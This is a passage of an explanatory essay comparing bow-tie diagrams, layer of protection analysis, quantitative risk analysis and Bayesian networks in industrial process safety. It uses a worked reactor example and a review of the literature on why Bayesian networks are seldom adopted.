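# Why Bayesian networks are widely studied but little used in industrial process safety

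## Bow-tie diagrams, layer of protection analysis, quantitative risk analysis and Bayesian networks

Process safety is the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries, chemical works, offshore platforms and other plants that handle hazardous materials. Its practitioners estimate how likely such accidents are, how much harm they would do, and whether the safeguards are enough. For more than two decades, researchers have published models of these accidents that use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each variable. The companies that run the plants (operators) and their regulators still rely mainly on bow-tie diagrams, layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and quantitative risk analysis (QRA). Even at DNV, a Norwegian risk consultancy with experts in Bayesian networks, use of the technique in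 risk services was "still rare", according to *Bayesian Networks in DNV* (Næss and Hanea, 2013).

One accident scenario illustrates all four methods. Chemicals react under pressure in a closed vessel, and an automatic control loop (a sensor, a controller and a valve) regulates the feed. If the loop fails with the valve open, the pressure climbs. An alarm sounds, and the control-room operator should shut off the feed by hand. If that does not happen, a safety instrumented function, which is an automatic trip with its own sensor, logic and valve, closes the feed. The last safeguard is a relief valve, a mechanical device that the pressure forces open. If it also sticks shut, the vessel may burst. The numbers given for this reactor below are illustrative and do not come from a real plant.

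### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram has a "top event" in the middle, which CCPS, the Center for Chemical Process Safety, defines as the moment of loss of control or loss of containment. For the reactor, that is the escape of its contents. Lines connect the top event to its causes on the left, such as the control-loop failure and perhaps a loss of cooling or a wrong charge of raw material, and to its consequences on the right, such as a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud. Barriers sit on these lines, with the alarm response, the trip and the relief valve on the left, and gas detectors, fire water and evacuation on the right. CCPS requires each barrier on the left to be able to stop the sequence completely on its own, while a barrier on the right need only reduce the harm.

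A bow-tie diagram can also show how a barrier degrades. Many relief valves have a block valve next to them, which maintenance workers close before removing the relief valve for testing. If someone forgets to reopen the block valve afterwards, the relief valve gives no protection. The diagram shows the closed block valve as a "degradation factor" attached to the relief valve, with its own controls, such as a seal on the open block valve and a periodic check.

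Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces the format to two techniques that were already common, the fault tree and the event tree. A fault tree works backwards from an event to the combinations of failures that cause it, and an event tree works forwards from the event to its possible consequences. A bow-tie diagram joins the two at that event. The earliest known mention is in 1979 course notes from the British chemical company ICI. The format spread after the Piper Alpha platform burned in the North Sea in 1988 and the public inquiry found that the industry understood its own hazards far too poorly. Shell funded research at two universities and became the first major company to adopt the bow-tie. Others followed towards the end of the 1990s.

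Plant staff do much of the work of building a bow-tie diagram. Lewis and Smith (2010), in *Lessons Learned from Real World Application of the Bow-tie Method*, describe the routine at their consultancy, Risktec. An analyst drafts the diagram from an earlier hazard study and a site visit. Staff from operations, maintenance, safety and management then correct it in a workshop, ideally led by an independent facilitator, because the exercise depends on people admitting which controls are weak. Afterwards the group lists the tasks that keep each barrier working, who does each task, how they know when to do it, and how someone checks that it was done.

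A bow-tie analysis turns knowledge of the plant into a diagram and a list of tasks, without requiring any probabilities. It helps managers decide which equipment to inspect first, whose job description covers the relief valve, and what to show a regulator as evidence of control. Pilkington adds that hazard studies done for a plant's design often go unused afterwards, and that the bow-tie is a way of bringing their contents into daily use. Lewis and Smith, who sell the method, acknowledge that it gives no absolute figure for risk, and they recommend other tools for modelling complex relationships between controls.

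### Layer of protection analysis

LOPA puts numbers on one path through the bow-tie, from a single cause to a single consequence. The analyst takes the yearly frequency of the initiating event and multiplies it by the chance that each safeguard fails when the plant needs it, its probability of failure on demand:

frequency of the consequence = frequency of the initiating event × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

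Only independent protection layers may be counted in the product. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), which includes CCPS, defines an independent protection layer as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario regardless of what started it or what any other layer does. The calculation for the reactor is as follows.

| Step in the scenario | Value | Frequency so far (per year) |
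|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails | 0.1 a year | 0.1 |
| Control-room operator does not respond to the alarm | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Safety instrumented function fails | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The estimated accident frequency is 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years on average. If the company's target for an accident of this severity is also 0.00001 a year, the reactor just meets it.

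Companies most often use LOPA to decide whether to install a safety instrumented function and how reliable it must be. Without the trip, the reactor's calculated frequency would be 0.0001 a year, ten times the target, so the company needs a trip that fails no more than once in ten demands. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level. Level 1, the lowest, covers failure probabilities from 0.01 up to but not including 0.1. The illustrative trip, at 0.1, falls just outside that band, so a real specification would require a slightly lower failure probability.

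Most of the values come from lookup tables. The software vendor BowTie Pro reproduces examples from the CCPS guidelines in which control-loop failure ranges from once a year to once a century, and one company chose 0.1 a year. The values for relief valves range from 0.1 to 0.00001, with 0.01 used for screening. The 0.1 for an alarm response is also a common table entry, but King (2015), in *LOPA*, insists that it holds only where the control-room operator has a clear instruction and ample time to carry it out.

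Whether the reactor meets its target can depend on how many causes the analysis includes. Textbook LOPA compares a single cause–consequence pair with the target, but King adds the contributions of every cause that can lead to the same event. In his worked example, three causes with frequencies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 a year have identical safeguards and give a total of 0.00045 a year. If the reactor's cooling also failed once in ten years, and the same three layers protected against that failure, the total would be 0.00002 a year and the reactor would miss its target.

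The other choice is where a safeguard begins and ends. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) reports that several companies checked their relief valves for a CCPS guideline and found that the valves themselves failed with a probability between 0.001 and 0.02. The block valves next to them were tagged as sealed open but had been closed by mistake with a probability of about 0.01 to 0.04. The guideline's committee therefore told sites to use 0.1 for a relief valve with ordinary block valves until an audit proved better performance or the site fitted more reliable hardware. Using 0.1 in the reactor's last row gives 0.0001 a year, so the plant now misses its risk target by a factor of ten, although the vessel and its valves have not changed.

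Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently, so LOPA's rules forbid, for example, counting the same work crew twice in one scenario. Where the layers are not independent, Bridges and colleagues say, LOPA does not apply and the analyst needs a fault tree or an event tree. They also admit that no rule can make the layers fully independent, because the same management systems support all of them, so the failure rates at a badly run site are likely to rise together.

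Companies developed LOPA internally. In the mid-1990s, draft standards for safety instrumented systems would have imposed a minimum integrity level for a given consequence, with little regard for a plant's other safeguards. Some of LOPA's originators wanted a way to argue against this requirement. Several companies presented their versions at a CCPS conference in October 1997, and the participants agreed that there should be a book on the method. CCPS published it in 2001, with Bridges and Dowell as the principal authors. King dates a further rise in LOPA's prominence to 2003, when IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, came out.

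The number of LOPAs performed since then is hard to count. Bridges and colleagues think it is probably several million, but they show no tally and work for a consultancy that sells such studies. Their estimate is also probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, because the same passage places the 2001 book "nearly 20 years ago". Even a tenth of that number would still put the method in mass use. The originators expected companies to apply LOPA to between 1% and 5% of the scenarios identified in a hazard study, but some of their clients now demand it for every scenario.

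Part of the appeal of layer of protection analysis is that it needs few people and little data. Bridges and colleagues say that one trained analyst with access to plant experts can usually do the analysis on a spreadsheet, although many companies convene a team, which King describes as the usual practice. The analyst starts with a scenario from an earlier hazard study, a few values from tables and a target. The result is a frequency that is accurate to the nearest factor of ten at best.

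### Quantitative risk analysis

LOPA considers events up to the vessel bursting, while a QRA also considers the deaths that could follow and covers a whole site or operating unit. According to AIChE's *Understand Your Vulnerabilities with Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2016), engineers developed the technique in the 1970s for aerospace, electronics and nuclear power, and the chemical industry refined it in the 1980s. The team gathers data on the plant, identifies how material could escape, estimates how often each release would happen, models the physical consequences, and adds up the risk. It then compares the total with a criterion and recommends improvements.

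For the reactor, a QRA would first add the size of the release. A sound vessel can withstand some excess pressure. Manufacturers test vessels at 130% or 150% of the pressure at which the relief valve opens, and Bridges and colleagues expect large leaks only above about 200%, and catastrophic rupture only at 300% or 400%, of the maximum working pressure. The QRA team would therefore estimate separate frequencies for leaks and ruptures. It would then calculate how the escaping gas spreads in different winds, whether and when it ignites, and how much heat, blast or poison reaches people.

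Suppose, again for illustration, that the reactor ruptures 0.00001 times a year, that the wind carries the cloud over the gatehouse in a fifth of cases, that the cloud ignites in half of those, and that a person standing there dies in half of the fires. The risk of death at the gatehouse from this event is 0.00001 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0000005 a year, which is one chance in two million. The team repeats the calculation for every release and every type of weather.

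The sum of these figures is the individual risk at each point, and lines through points of equal risk form contours around the plant. By convention, analysts assume that a person is outdoors at each point 24 hours a day and does nothing to escape. Societal risk is calculated separately and depends on how many people are actually there. An empty field and a gatehouse with six guards can have the same individual risk, but only the gatehouse adds to the societal risk. Analysts plot societal risk as an F–N curve, which gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

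A QRA takes time, specialists, and software to model fires, explosions and gas dispersion. Bridges and colleagues estimate that LOPA can settle 99% of the questions that call for numbers in a tenth of the time. A QRA can also answer site-wide questions, such as where to put an occupied building, whether a town may expand towards the site boundary, and which of forty possible releases contributes most to the total risk.

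### The Bayesian network

Næss and Hanea describe conventional QRA as working mostly with single best estimates and treating many factors as independent. Their example of what this can miss is the wind, which on an offshore platform affects where gas drifts, whether the gas reaches an ignition source, whether smoke gets into the crew's refuge, and which way the lifeboats float. A Bayesian network lets the analyst enter the wind once and connect it to everything it influences.

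Formally, a Bayesian network has two parts. The first is a diagram in which arrows join variables without ever forming a loop; the variables that point to another variable are its parents. The second is a conditional probability table for each variable, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. Together they determine the joint probability, meaning the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values at once:

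P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". A variable without parents has its own unconditional probabilities. Ten variables with two states each have 1,024 possible combinations, and a full description of them takes 1,023 separate numbers. If no variable has more than two parents, the network needs at most 40. This reduction shrinks quickly as arrows are added, because each additional two-state parent doubles the size of the child's table. A child with five such parents has a table of 32 rows, and a child with ten has 1,024.

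Næss and Hanea illustrate the calculation with an oil well. A "kick" is a sudden inflow of fluid from the rock into the well, and the engineer in charge of the drilling mud has to respond to it properly. Their network has three variables: the engineer's competence, whether the mud mix contains a critical error, and whether the response to the kick fails. The engineer's competence is good with probability 0.8 and poor with probability 0.2. Using forward inference, which runs from causes to effects, the software calculates from the tables that the response fails with probability 0.0018.

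Backward inference starts from the effect. If the analyst enters as a fact that the response has failed, the software recalculates every other variable by the rules of conditional probability, and the chance that the engineer's competence was poor rises from 0.2 to 0.557. The published figures imply that a poor engineer mishandles about five kicks in a thousand and a good one about one, so a failure is evidence of poor competence, although far from proof. A fault tree in its usual form cannot represent this uncertainty, because a given combination of causes either produces the event or does not. In the network, even a poor engineer with a faulty mix fails with a probability of 0.99, not 1.

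On the reactor, a network could include the quality of maintenance as a parent of both the trip and the relief valve, so evidence that one had been neglected would raise the estimated failure probability of the other. The network would also need a fixed time period, because LOPA uses events per year, whereas the entries in a network's tables are probabilities. Næss and Hanea list the awkwardness of handling frequencies among the drawbacks of Bayesian networks. An analyst can choose a period of one year, in which a control loop that fails at random at a rate of 0.1 a year has a probability of about 0.095 of failing at least once.

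Building a network requires an analyst who knows the technique, experts who can supply probabilities where no data exist, and software, some of it free. The network's output probabilities change as soon as someone enters a new fact, which suits decisions on a running plant, such as whether to continue a job while one safeguard is out of service. An influence diagram adds the available decisions and the value of each outcome to the network. For the reactor, the decisions might be to keep running or to shut down and test the relief valve, with a cost assigned to lost production and a much larger one to a rupture. The software then calculates which decision has the better expected value.

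### Published, piloted and routine use

A statement that a method "is used" in process safety often means that a researcher has published a worked example. Even if the example describes a real plant, the people there may not have acted on the result or even read it.

A pilot involves a company. One example is the demonstration tool that DNV's SOUL project produced in 2012 for the risk of a blowout (an uncontrolled release from an oil well), with a network of about 150 variables. DNV's MARV project went further and applied networks to pipelines for two clients, Kuwait Oil Company and Zakum Development Company. A project that developers carry out with a single client is still a pilot, even when it covers real equipment, because it does not show whether the client will keep using the model after the developers leave.

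A method counts as adopted only when its use is routine, meaning that a company's ordinary procedures call for it and people who had no part in inventing it apply it to decisions about real plants. LOPA clearly meets this standard. King calls its position among risk assessment techniques "arguably dominant", and Marszal (2023), in *Expanding from LOPA to quantitative bow tie analysis*, calls it ubiquitous while criticising its restriction to one cause and one consequence. Pilkington describes bow-ties as commonplace across several industries, although he says their popularity for major accident hazards, as opposed to everyday occupational safety, is fairly recent.

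Different meanings of "use" are easily confused when discussing Bayesian networks, sometimes within a single table. Næss and Hanea listed the colleagues who had answered their survey and what each had applied the networks to. The entries included shipping studies and the pipeline work, but also "academic experience" and, in one case, a project for which someone had only proposed using them.

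## What the academic literature has produced

Zerrouki, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries*, found 160 journal papers from 2006 to 2018 that applied Bayesian networks to chemical plants and other process industries. The yearly number jumped after 2012 and was highest in 2018. Zerrouki and colleagues read this as growth in the application of the method, but they counted papers, which can be written without involving anyone at a plant.

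### What the reviews counted

For their review, a conference paper, Zerrouki and colleagues searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, Thomson Reuters and Algeria's national documentation service for phrases such as "Bayesian network", "process safety" and "chemical plants". They kept articles in indexed scientific journals and discarded conference papers and book chapters. These rules keep a review manageable but make it a poor guide to what companies do, because company engineers have less reason than academics to publish in journals. The same rules would have excluded the 1997 conference presentations that made LOPA public.

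The split by purpose is not very informative. The review covers accident modelling, fault diagnosis and maintenance, but its two largest categories are "safety and risk analysis", with 20% of the papers, and "risk assessment", with 15%, which are hard to tell apart. Zerrouki and colleagues call these two categories the majority in their conclusions, although together they make up only 35% of the papers. The split by journal is clearer. Four journals on safety, reliability and loss prevention published 92 of the 160 papers, while AIChE's *Process Safety Progress* published five.

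The papers also come from few places. Canada accounts for 70 of them, and one group at Memorial University of Newfoundland wrote more than 86% of those, or about 60 papers, three-eighths of the total. All 26 papers from the Netherlands come from one group at Delft University of Technology, and 84% of Australia's 25 come from the Australian Maritime College. These figures overlap because a paper with authors in two countries counts for both. Zerrouki and colleagues attribute Canada's lead to its oil industry and to government concern about offshore safety. A simpler explanation is that one professor and his students were very productive. Of the nine works that the review names as most cited, seven have both Faisal Khan of Memorial and his former doctoral student Nima Khakzad among their authors.

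Two other reviews cover more industries. Weber, Medina-Oliva and colleagues (2012), in *Overview on Bayesian networks applications for dependability, risk analysis and maintenance areas*, started from a database of 7,000 references on Bayesian networks, extracted 200 on those three subjects (less than 3%), and reported a rising trend. Kabir and Papadopoulos (2019), in *Applications of Bayesian Networks and Petri Nets*, separate work on methods from work on applications, but give neither a search method nor a total. Their table of networks derived from other kinds of diagram has 38 entries for methods and 12 for applications, with two appearing in both. The applications include train control systems, steel construction and one offshore drilling operation.

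Neither Zerrouki and colleagues nor Kabir and Papadopoulos record whether a plant supplied the data, whether any author worked for an operator, or whether anyone used the model afterwards. Someone could establish the first two by checking each paper, but the third would require follow-up, because a paper usually appears before anyone has had time to use its model routinely. Leonelli (2024) did some similar coding in *bnRep*, a collection of 214 Bayesian networks from more than 150 academic publications in all fields. It records whether each network's structure and probabilities came from data, experts or elsewhere, but this does not show whether anyone has used the network to make a decision.

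### From fault trees to dynamic networks

Much of this work starts from a diagram that engineers already have. In 1998, Torres-Toledano and Sucar turned reliability block diagrams, which show the parts that must work for a system to work, into Bayesian networks. Bobbio and three co-authors did the same for fault trees in 2001, and Kabir and Papadopoulos call this the pioneering work on translating fault trees into Bayesian networks.

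Translating a fault tree into a Bayesian network is mechanical. The reactor's automatic trip, for example, fails if its sensor, logic or valve fails. In a fault tree, these three failures feed an OR gate. In the network, each failure becomes a variable without parents, and the gate becomes a variable with those three as its parents. The gate's conditional probability table gives the trip a failure probability of 1 in the seven rows where at least one part has failed and 0 in the row where none has.

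If the sensor fails with probability 0.03, the logic with 0.01 and the valve with 0.06, both diagrams give the trip a failure probability of about 0.097. Backward inference from a failed trip raises the probability that the valve failed from 0.06 to 0.62. An analyst could work that out by hand from such a small fault tree. The network becomes more useful when the analyst replaces some of the ones and zeros in its probability tables with probabilities in between, for example because some sensor faults set off the trip instead of blocking it.

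Starting from a fault tree also greatly reduces the work of filling in the network's probability tables. Kabir and Papadopoulos translated a fault tree with 13 basic events, divided time into five intervals, and needed 17,574 table entries. Software could fill in 17,496 of them because they were 0 or 1, which left 78 to set by hand. However, any mistake in the fault tree carries over to the network.

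In 2011, Khakzad, Khan and Paul Amyotte compared fault trees with Bayesian networks for process plants, in a paper that had more than 300 citations by the time of Zerrouki and colleagues' review. They then published a procedure for translating a whole bow-tie into a Bayesian network. The left side is translated like any other fault tree. On the right, each barrier becomes a variable, and one further variable lists the possible outcomes. The analyst can then add arrows between the two sides, for example to show that a power cut both stops the reactor's cooling and disables the gas detectors. A bow-tie cannot model such a dependency between a cause and a barrier, according to Khakzad's doctoral thesis at Memorial, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012).

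Later variants handle change over time and large models. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats its variables at each time step, so the condition of a relief valve this month can depend on its condition last month. Dynamic networks are the most common type in Zerrouki and colleagues' collection after ordinary ones. An object-oriented network divides a large model into smaller networks that connect through a few shared variables. Khakzad Rostami used one to model offshore blowouts because a single network could become too complicated to follow.

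Refinements tend to create problems for other papers to solve. Some accidents happen only if two failures occur in a particular order. One standard way of modelling this uses a table with (n + 1)³ entries for each such pair of failures, where n is the number of time intervals, so ten intervals require 1,331 entries. Khakzad Rostami devised an algorithm that splits the table into two smaller ones. Kabir and Papadopoulos object that the algorithm makes the network unsuitable for backward inference, which is one of the main reasons for building a Bayesian network.

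### "Extensively used" and "rather rare"

Reviewers tend to treat this literature as evidence of wide use. Kabir and Papadopoulos write that the process industries have widely used risk assessment based on Bayesian networks, and cite papers that propose or compare methods. Roy, Srivastava and Sinha (2014), in *Risk and reliability assessment in chemical process industries using Bayesian methods*, call the techniques they review "extensively used", although their subject is Bayesian statistics more generally. They intended the review as a reference guide for scholars.

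Malinowski (2025) gave nearly the opposite description in *A safety model for industrial environment based on the Bayesian network paradigm*, presented at that year's European Safety and Reliability Conference. He writes that much of the literature is theoretical or offers only general guidelines, and that publications on specific applications are "rather rare".

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an application. Zerrouki and colleagues accept any journal paper on a relevant subject, while Malinowski wants a network that spells out the events in a particular kind of facility. He gives no count of papers that meet this standard and says he is not attempting a comprehensive review, so "rather rare" is one researcher's impression.

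Malinowski's own modest contribution to filling the gap is a network for a biogas plant, covering the tank where the gas forms and the station that purifies it. It draws on a project that consulted the supervising engineer of one such plant. Malinowski provides the diagrams and the logic for some of the events, such as that serious injury follows if there is a fire or explosion and someone is nearby. He does not provide failure probabilities for the plant, so a reader could trace possible causes through the network but could not calculate the risk. If this counts as a specific application, it still falls well short of what an operator would need for a decision that depends on numbers.

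Philippe Weber, who led the 2012 review that reported the rising trend, returned to the subject four years later with Simon. In *Benefits of Bayesian Network Models*, Weber and Simon (2016) described the technique as "not fully accepted in the industry", despite the large number of publications. They say that engineers question whether the models and their estimates are valid, and attribute this to the generality of Bayesian networks, which were not designed for reliability work and have no special vocabulary for it. Kabir and Papadopoulos similarly complain that there are few formal guidelines for building a network from scratch, so two analysts can produce different networks for the same system, one of them needlessly complicated.

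Some companies may use Bayesian networks without publishing them, since an operator with a good model may have commercial reasons to keep it private. However, LOPA and the bow-tie also developed inside companies, and they became visible through conferences, guidelines and software. Routine use of Bayesian networks on a similar scale would probably have left similar traces by now.

### Why papers accumulate without adoption

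Researchers have good reasons to keep producing new methods. Universities award doctorates for original contributions, and Khakzad Rostami's thesis has a chapter called "Novelty and Contribution", which includes the new algorithm and two revised methods for modelling sequences of failures. He writes in the conclusions that the focus was on "methods rather than numbers". That is reasonable for a thesis, but an operator deciding whether to fit another trip needs the numbers.

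Journals can encourage this too. The journal *Safety* invited papers for a special issue, *Application of Bayesian Networks to System Safety and Reliability*, defined by the technique rather than by a problem that plants wanted to solve. Researchers also move on to other techniques. In the same year as Zerrouki and colleagues' review, *Dynamic RAMS Analysis Using Advanced Probabilistic Approach* (Taleb-Berrouane, Khan and Kamil, 2019) proposed a new approach for oil and gas facilities that uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. These examples show what researchers publish, but career incentives are an inferred explanation for it. The 38 method entries and 12 application entries in Kabir and Papadopoulos's table fit that explanation, but they would also fit a young field that is still working out its tools.

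The thesis also shows why public accidents make attractive case studies. Khakzad Rostami models a dust explosion at an Imperial Sugar factory, a heat exchanger explosion at Goodyear, and an ignition of vapour from a mixing tank, for which he draws on a 2007 report by the US Chemical Safety Board. Researchers can learn from a published investigation what equipment was there and how it failed, without needing a company's permission or maintenance records, and others can check the model against the same account. This access is useful because, as Khakzad Rostami says, most of his methods need large amounts of good data that are often hard to obtain. But a study of a past accident does not inform a pending decision at the plant, such as whether to replace a relief valve.

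More recent papers do not all follow this pattern. *A data-driven Bayesian network of management and organizational factors* (Yang, Demichela and colleagues, 2024) uses data to build a network of the conditions behind human error in the process industry. Its five authors work at the Politecnico di Torino and at a university and an equipment-science academy in Zhejiang, and none lists a plant operator as an affiliation. A company may still have helped, since an author list does not show where the data came from.

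There is less direct evidence about what happens to a model after publication. Kabir and Papadopoulos point out that someone has to revise the network whenever the system's design changes, but grants usually pay for a project with an end date. A Polish state research agency funded the project behind Malinowski's biogas network. In his paper, Malinowski plans more detailed models and new algorithms but doesn't say who would keep a model up to date at a working plant. The claim that nobody pays for this work in process safety is therefore a plausible inference.

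A usable copy of a published network can be hard to find. Leonelli reports that three collections held 31, 75 and 46 networks from all fields, and that such collections are not consistently updated. Together they held at most 152 networks, fewer than the number of journal papers that Zerrouki and colleagues had found by 2018 on the process industries alone. Software was another obstacle. Many programs for Bayesian analysis existed when Khakzad Rostami finished his thesis in 2012, but he knew of none for the dynamic risk analysis he was proposing. Like a Bayesian network, a LOPA goes out of date when the plant changes, but a trained engineer at the site can usually correct it in a spreadsheet.

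## The same hazard analysed both ways

The LOPA calculation, which put the reactor's accident frequency at 0.00001 a year, exactly on its target, assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the same people maintain both the automatic trip and the relief valve, poor maintenance makes the two more likely to fail together. A Bayesian network can represent this dependence with one extra variable, the quality of maintenance. The numbers used here, like the reactor's other numbers, are illustrative.

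### One shared cause

Suppose that maintenance is poor with probability 0.1. The trip then fails with probability 0.55, compared with 0.05 under good maintenance, and the relief valve fails with probability 0.055, compared with 0.005. On average, the trip still fails once in ten demands (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.1) and the relief valve once in a hundred, as in the LOPA. But the probability that both fail together is now:

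0.9 × 0.05 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.055 = 0.00325

LOPA gives the probability that both devices fail as 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, compared with 0.00325 when the effect of poor maintenance is included. The control loop fails and the control-room operator misses the alarm 0.01 times a year, so the higher probability raises the calculated accident frequency from 0.00001 to 0.0000325 a year, more than three times the target. If both devices have failed, the probability that maintenance was poor is 0.003025 ÷ 0.00325, or 0.93.

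A weaker link between maintenance and failure gives a very different answer, even though the averages are still the same:

| | No link | Weak link | Strong link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip fails (good / poor maintenance) | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.09 / 0.19 | 0.05 / 0.55 |
| Relief valve fails (good / poor maintenance) | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.009 / 0.019 | 0.005 / 0.055 |
| Both fail | 0.001 | 0.00109 | 0.00325 |
| Accident frequency (per year) | 0.00001 | 0.0000109 | 0.0000325 |
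| Maintenance was poor, if both failed | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

Even with the weak link, the reactor misses its target by 9%, because it had no margin to begin with. That excess is negligible in a method that is accurate to the nearest factor of ten at best. The strong link's factor of 3.25 is also within that error, but a company that compares its result with a fixed target would have to act on it.

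The extra probability of a double failure has a simple formula. If q is the probability of poor maintenance, it equals

q × (1 − q) × (increase in the trip's failure probability) × (increase in the relief valve's failure probability)

where each increase is the difference between poor and good maintenance. For the strong link this is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00225, and for the weak link it is 0.00009. The answer therefore depends on two differences that nobody has measured for this reactor. LOPA's lookup tables don't help, because they give one failure probability for each device.

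Measuring the link directly would be slow. A company that tested both devices together 1,000 times would expect one double failure if there were no link and about three if the link were strong. If it saw two, it could hardly tell the cases apart, since the probability of exactly two is about 0.2 in both. The strong link would show up sooner in the trip's own records, because at one plant in ten the trip would fail more than half its tests. The weak link would take much longer to find, and the company would also need to grade maintenance the same way at every site.

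If the analyst has numbers for the link, the network can be useful in daily operation. Suppose the trip fails a routine test. With the strong link, the estimated failure probability of the relief valve rises from 0.01 to 0.0325, which might be a good reason to test the valve early. With the weak link, it rises only to 0.0109. LOPA would leave it at 0.01 in both cases.

The analyst can also compare remedies. With the strong link, the reactor would meet its target without new equipment if the probability of poor maintenance fell from 0.1 to 0.025. Having separate crews maintain the two devices would also be enough, provided the quality of one crew's work was independent of the other's. The ordinary LOPA calculation has no input for either change.

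### The conventional reply

Defenders of LOPA can reply that Bridges and colleagues already call for a fault tree or an event tree when layers are dependent. An event tree is easy to draw for the reactor. Its first branch separates good maintenance from poor, and the next two show whether the trip and the relief valve work. The two paths on which both fail have probabilities of 0.000225 and 0.003025, which add up to the same 0.00325. Dividing 0.003025 by 0.00325 then gives the probability that maintenance was poor, given that both failed.

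Khakzad Rostami writes that standard fault trees are unsuitable for accidents with common causes or dependent failures. With a single shared cause, this limitation matters little in practice, because the analyst can calculate the tree once for good maintenance and once for poor maintenance and average the results. The network's advantage grows with the number of shared causes. Ten causes with two states each would require 1,024 calculations, whereas a network needs only ten more variables, with arrows to the devices that each one affects.

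The conventional reply also works only if someone notices the dependence. King warns that LOPA's apparent simplicity gives "a false sense of security", because analysts can show enough risk reduction on paper without properly understanding the scenario. An analyst who has not noticed that one crew maintains both devices has no reason to switch to a fault tree, and would probably also leave that dependence out of a Bayesian network.

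### How many probabilities a network needs

The LOPA of the reactor needs four numbers, while the network needs seven, which is still manageable. The network needs one number each for the control loop, the alarm response and the quality of maintenance, and two each for the trip and the relief valve.

The list grows quickly when many conditions affect the same device, because each two-state parent doubles the device's table. A table with n such parents needs 2ⁿ probabilities, so eight parents require 256. An expert might have to estimate how often the trip fails when maintenance is poor, the last test is overdue, the sensor is new, the crew is short-staffed and four other conditions hold. Most experts will never have seen most of these combinations.

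Unnikrishnan (2016) had this problem with a network for pipeline leaks in his thesis, *Evaluation of Bayesian Networks for Risk Assessment of Major Hazards*. One variable, damage by outsiders (such as someone digging through the pipe), has eleven parents. Unnikrishnan gives the size of its table as 2¹¹ × 11, or 22,528 entries. The correct number of probabilities is 2¹¹, or 2,048, which is still far too many to ask an expert for.

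His solution is a common shortcut called noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself with a certain probability, regardless of which other causes are present. A further number, the leak, is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present. The probability of the effect is then

1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. This takes n + 1 numbers, so eight parents need nine instead of 256, and Unnikrishnan's eleven need twelve.

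The same pipeline network uses noisy-OR for human error, with a leak of 0.005 and four causes: inadequate training (0.20), missing or unreviewed manuals (0.10), out-of-date drawings (0.15) and a poor safety culture (0.10). If training is inadequate and the drawings are out of date, the probability of human error is 1 − 0.995 × 0.80 × 0.85, or about 0.32. If all four causes are present, it is about 0.45.

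The drawback of noisy-OR is that it rules out interactions between causes. A well-trained engineer may notice that a drawing is wrong, while a badly trained one may follow it. Out-of-date drawings would then be fairly harmless on their own but dangerous when combined with poor training, and the true probability for the pair could be well above 0.32. The formula has no parameter for this extra risk. A similar problem arises with protections that can replace one another. A missing warning post probably matters less where a concrete slab covers the pipe, but under noisy-OR its contribution, p, is the same with or without the slab.

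An analyst can fill in the full table for the few causes known to interact and use noisy-OR for the rest. This is a reasonable compromise, but it requires knowing which causes interact, which is part of what the analyst hoped to learn from the network.

### The case for networks

The best-known argument that Bayesian networks are worth the trouble is *Bayesian networks make LOPA more effective, QRA more transparent and flexible* (Pasman and Rogers, 2013). Pasman and Rogers regard QRA as the ideal method in principle, but say it is a last resort because it is expensive and slow and the data are scarce. Its software is expensive, its calculations are hard to follow, and it offers little freedom to try out different scenarios and safeguards. LOPA is more popular because it is simpler, but it may leave out credible scenarios and so allow "calamitous surprises". They propose using Bayesian networks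 to improve both methods, and to weigh the costs and gains of a decision against its risks.

They argue that a network can use a range of values where LOPA uses a single number. For the reactor, suppose the relief valve's failure probability is either 0.004, with a probability of 0.75, or 0.028, with a probability of 0.25. The average is still 0.01, so the average accident frequency is still on target. But the analyst can now tell the plant manager that there is a one in four chance that the true frequency is 0.000028 a year, nearly three times the target. The manager might then pay for a better valve, or at least for an inspection to find out which value is right. Someone could do the same calculation in a spreadsheet, but this becomes awkward when many uncertain values depend on each other.

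The argument about missing scenarios is weaker. A network can hold more scenarios than a single LOPA, but somebody still has to think of them. Unnikrishnan says industrial QRAs generally did not consider that a pool of spilled fuel could evaporate and explode as a vapour cloud until this happened at the Buncefield depot in England and at Indian Oil's terminal in Jaipur. A network built from the scenarios in those QRAs would also have left out this explosion.

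In *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, Pasman and Rogers accept that many decisions about risk need only a semi-quantitative method, and that a fully quantitative one is for complex or problematic cases. The practical question is therefore how often a Bayesian network would lead to a different decision than a simpler method would. Three published comparisons give some evidence on this.

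### The same inputs give the same results

Khakzad Rostami tried out his translation of bow-ties on a 2006 fire in Bellwood, Illinois, that killed one person and injured two. Steam coils were heating flammable solvents in an open tank. The temperature control failed and the mixture boiled. A broken fan belt had disabled the ventilation, so the vapour spilled out and caught fire. The right side of his bow-tie has three barriers (ignition prevention, a sprinkler and an alarm), which lead to eight outcomes.

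The network gave the same probability as the bow-tie for every outcome. For the worst one, a fire with heavy damage and many deaths, both gave about one in 57 million. The agreement is a useful check that the translation works, but it was almost certain, because a correct translation keeps the same events and probabilities.

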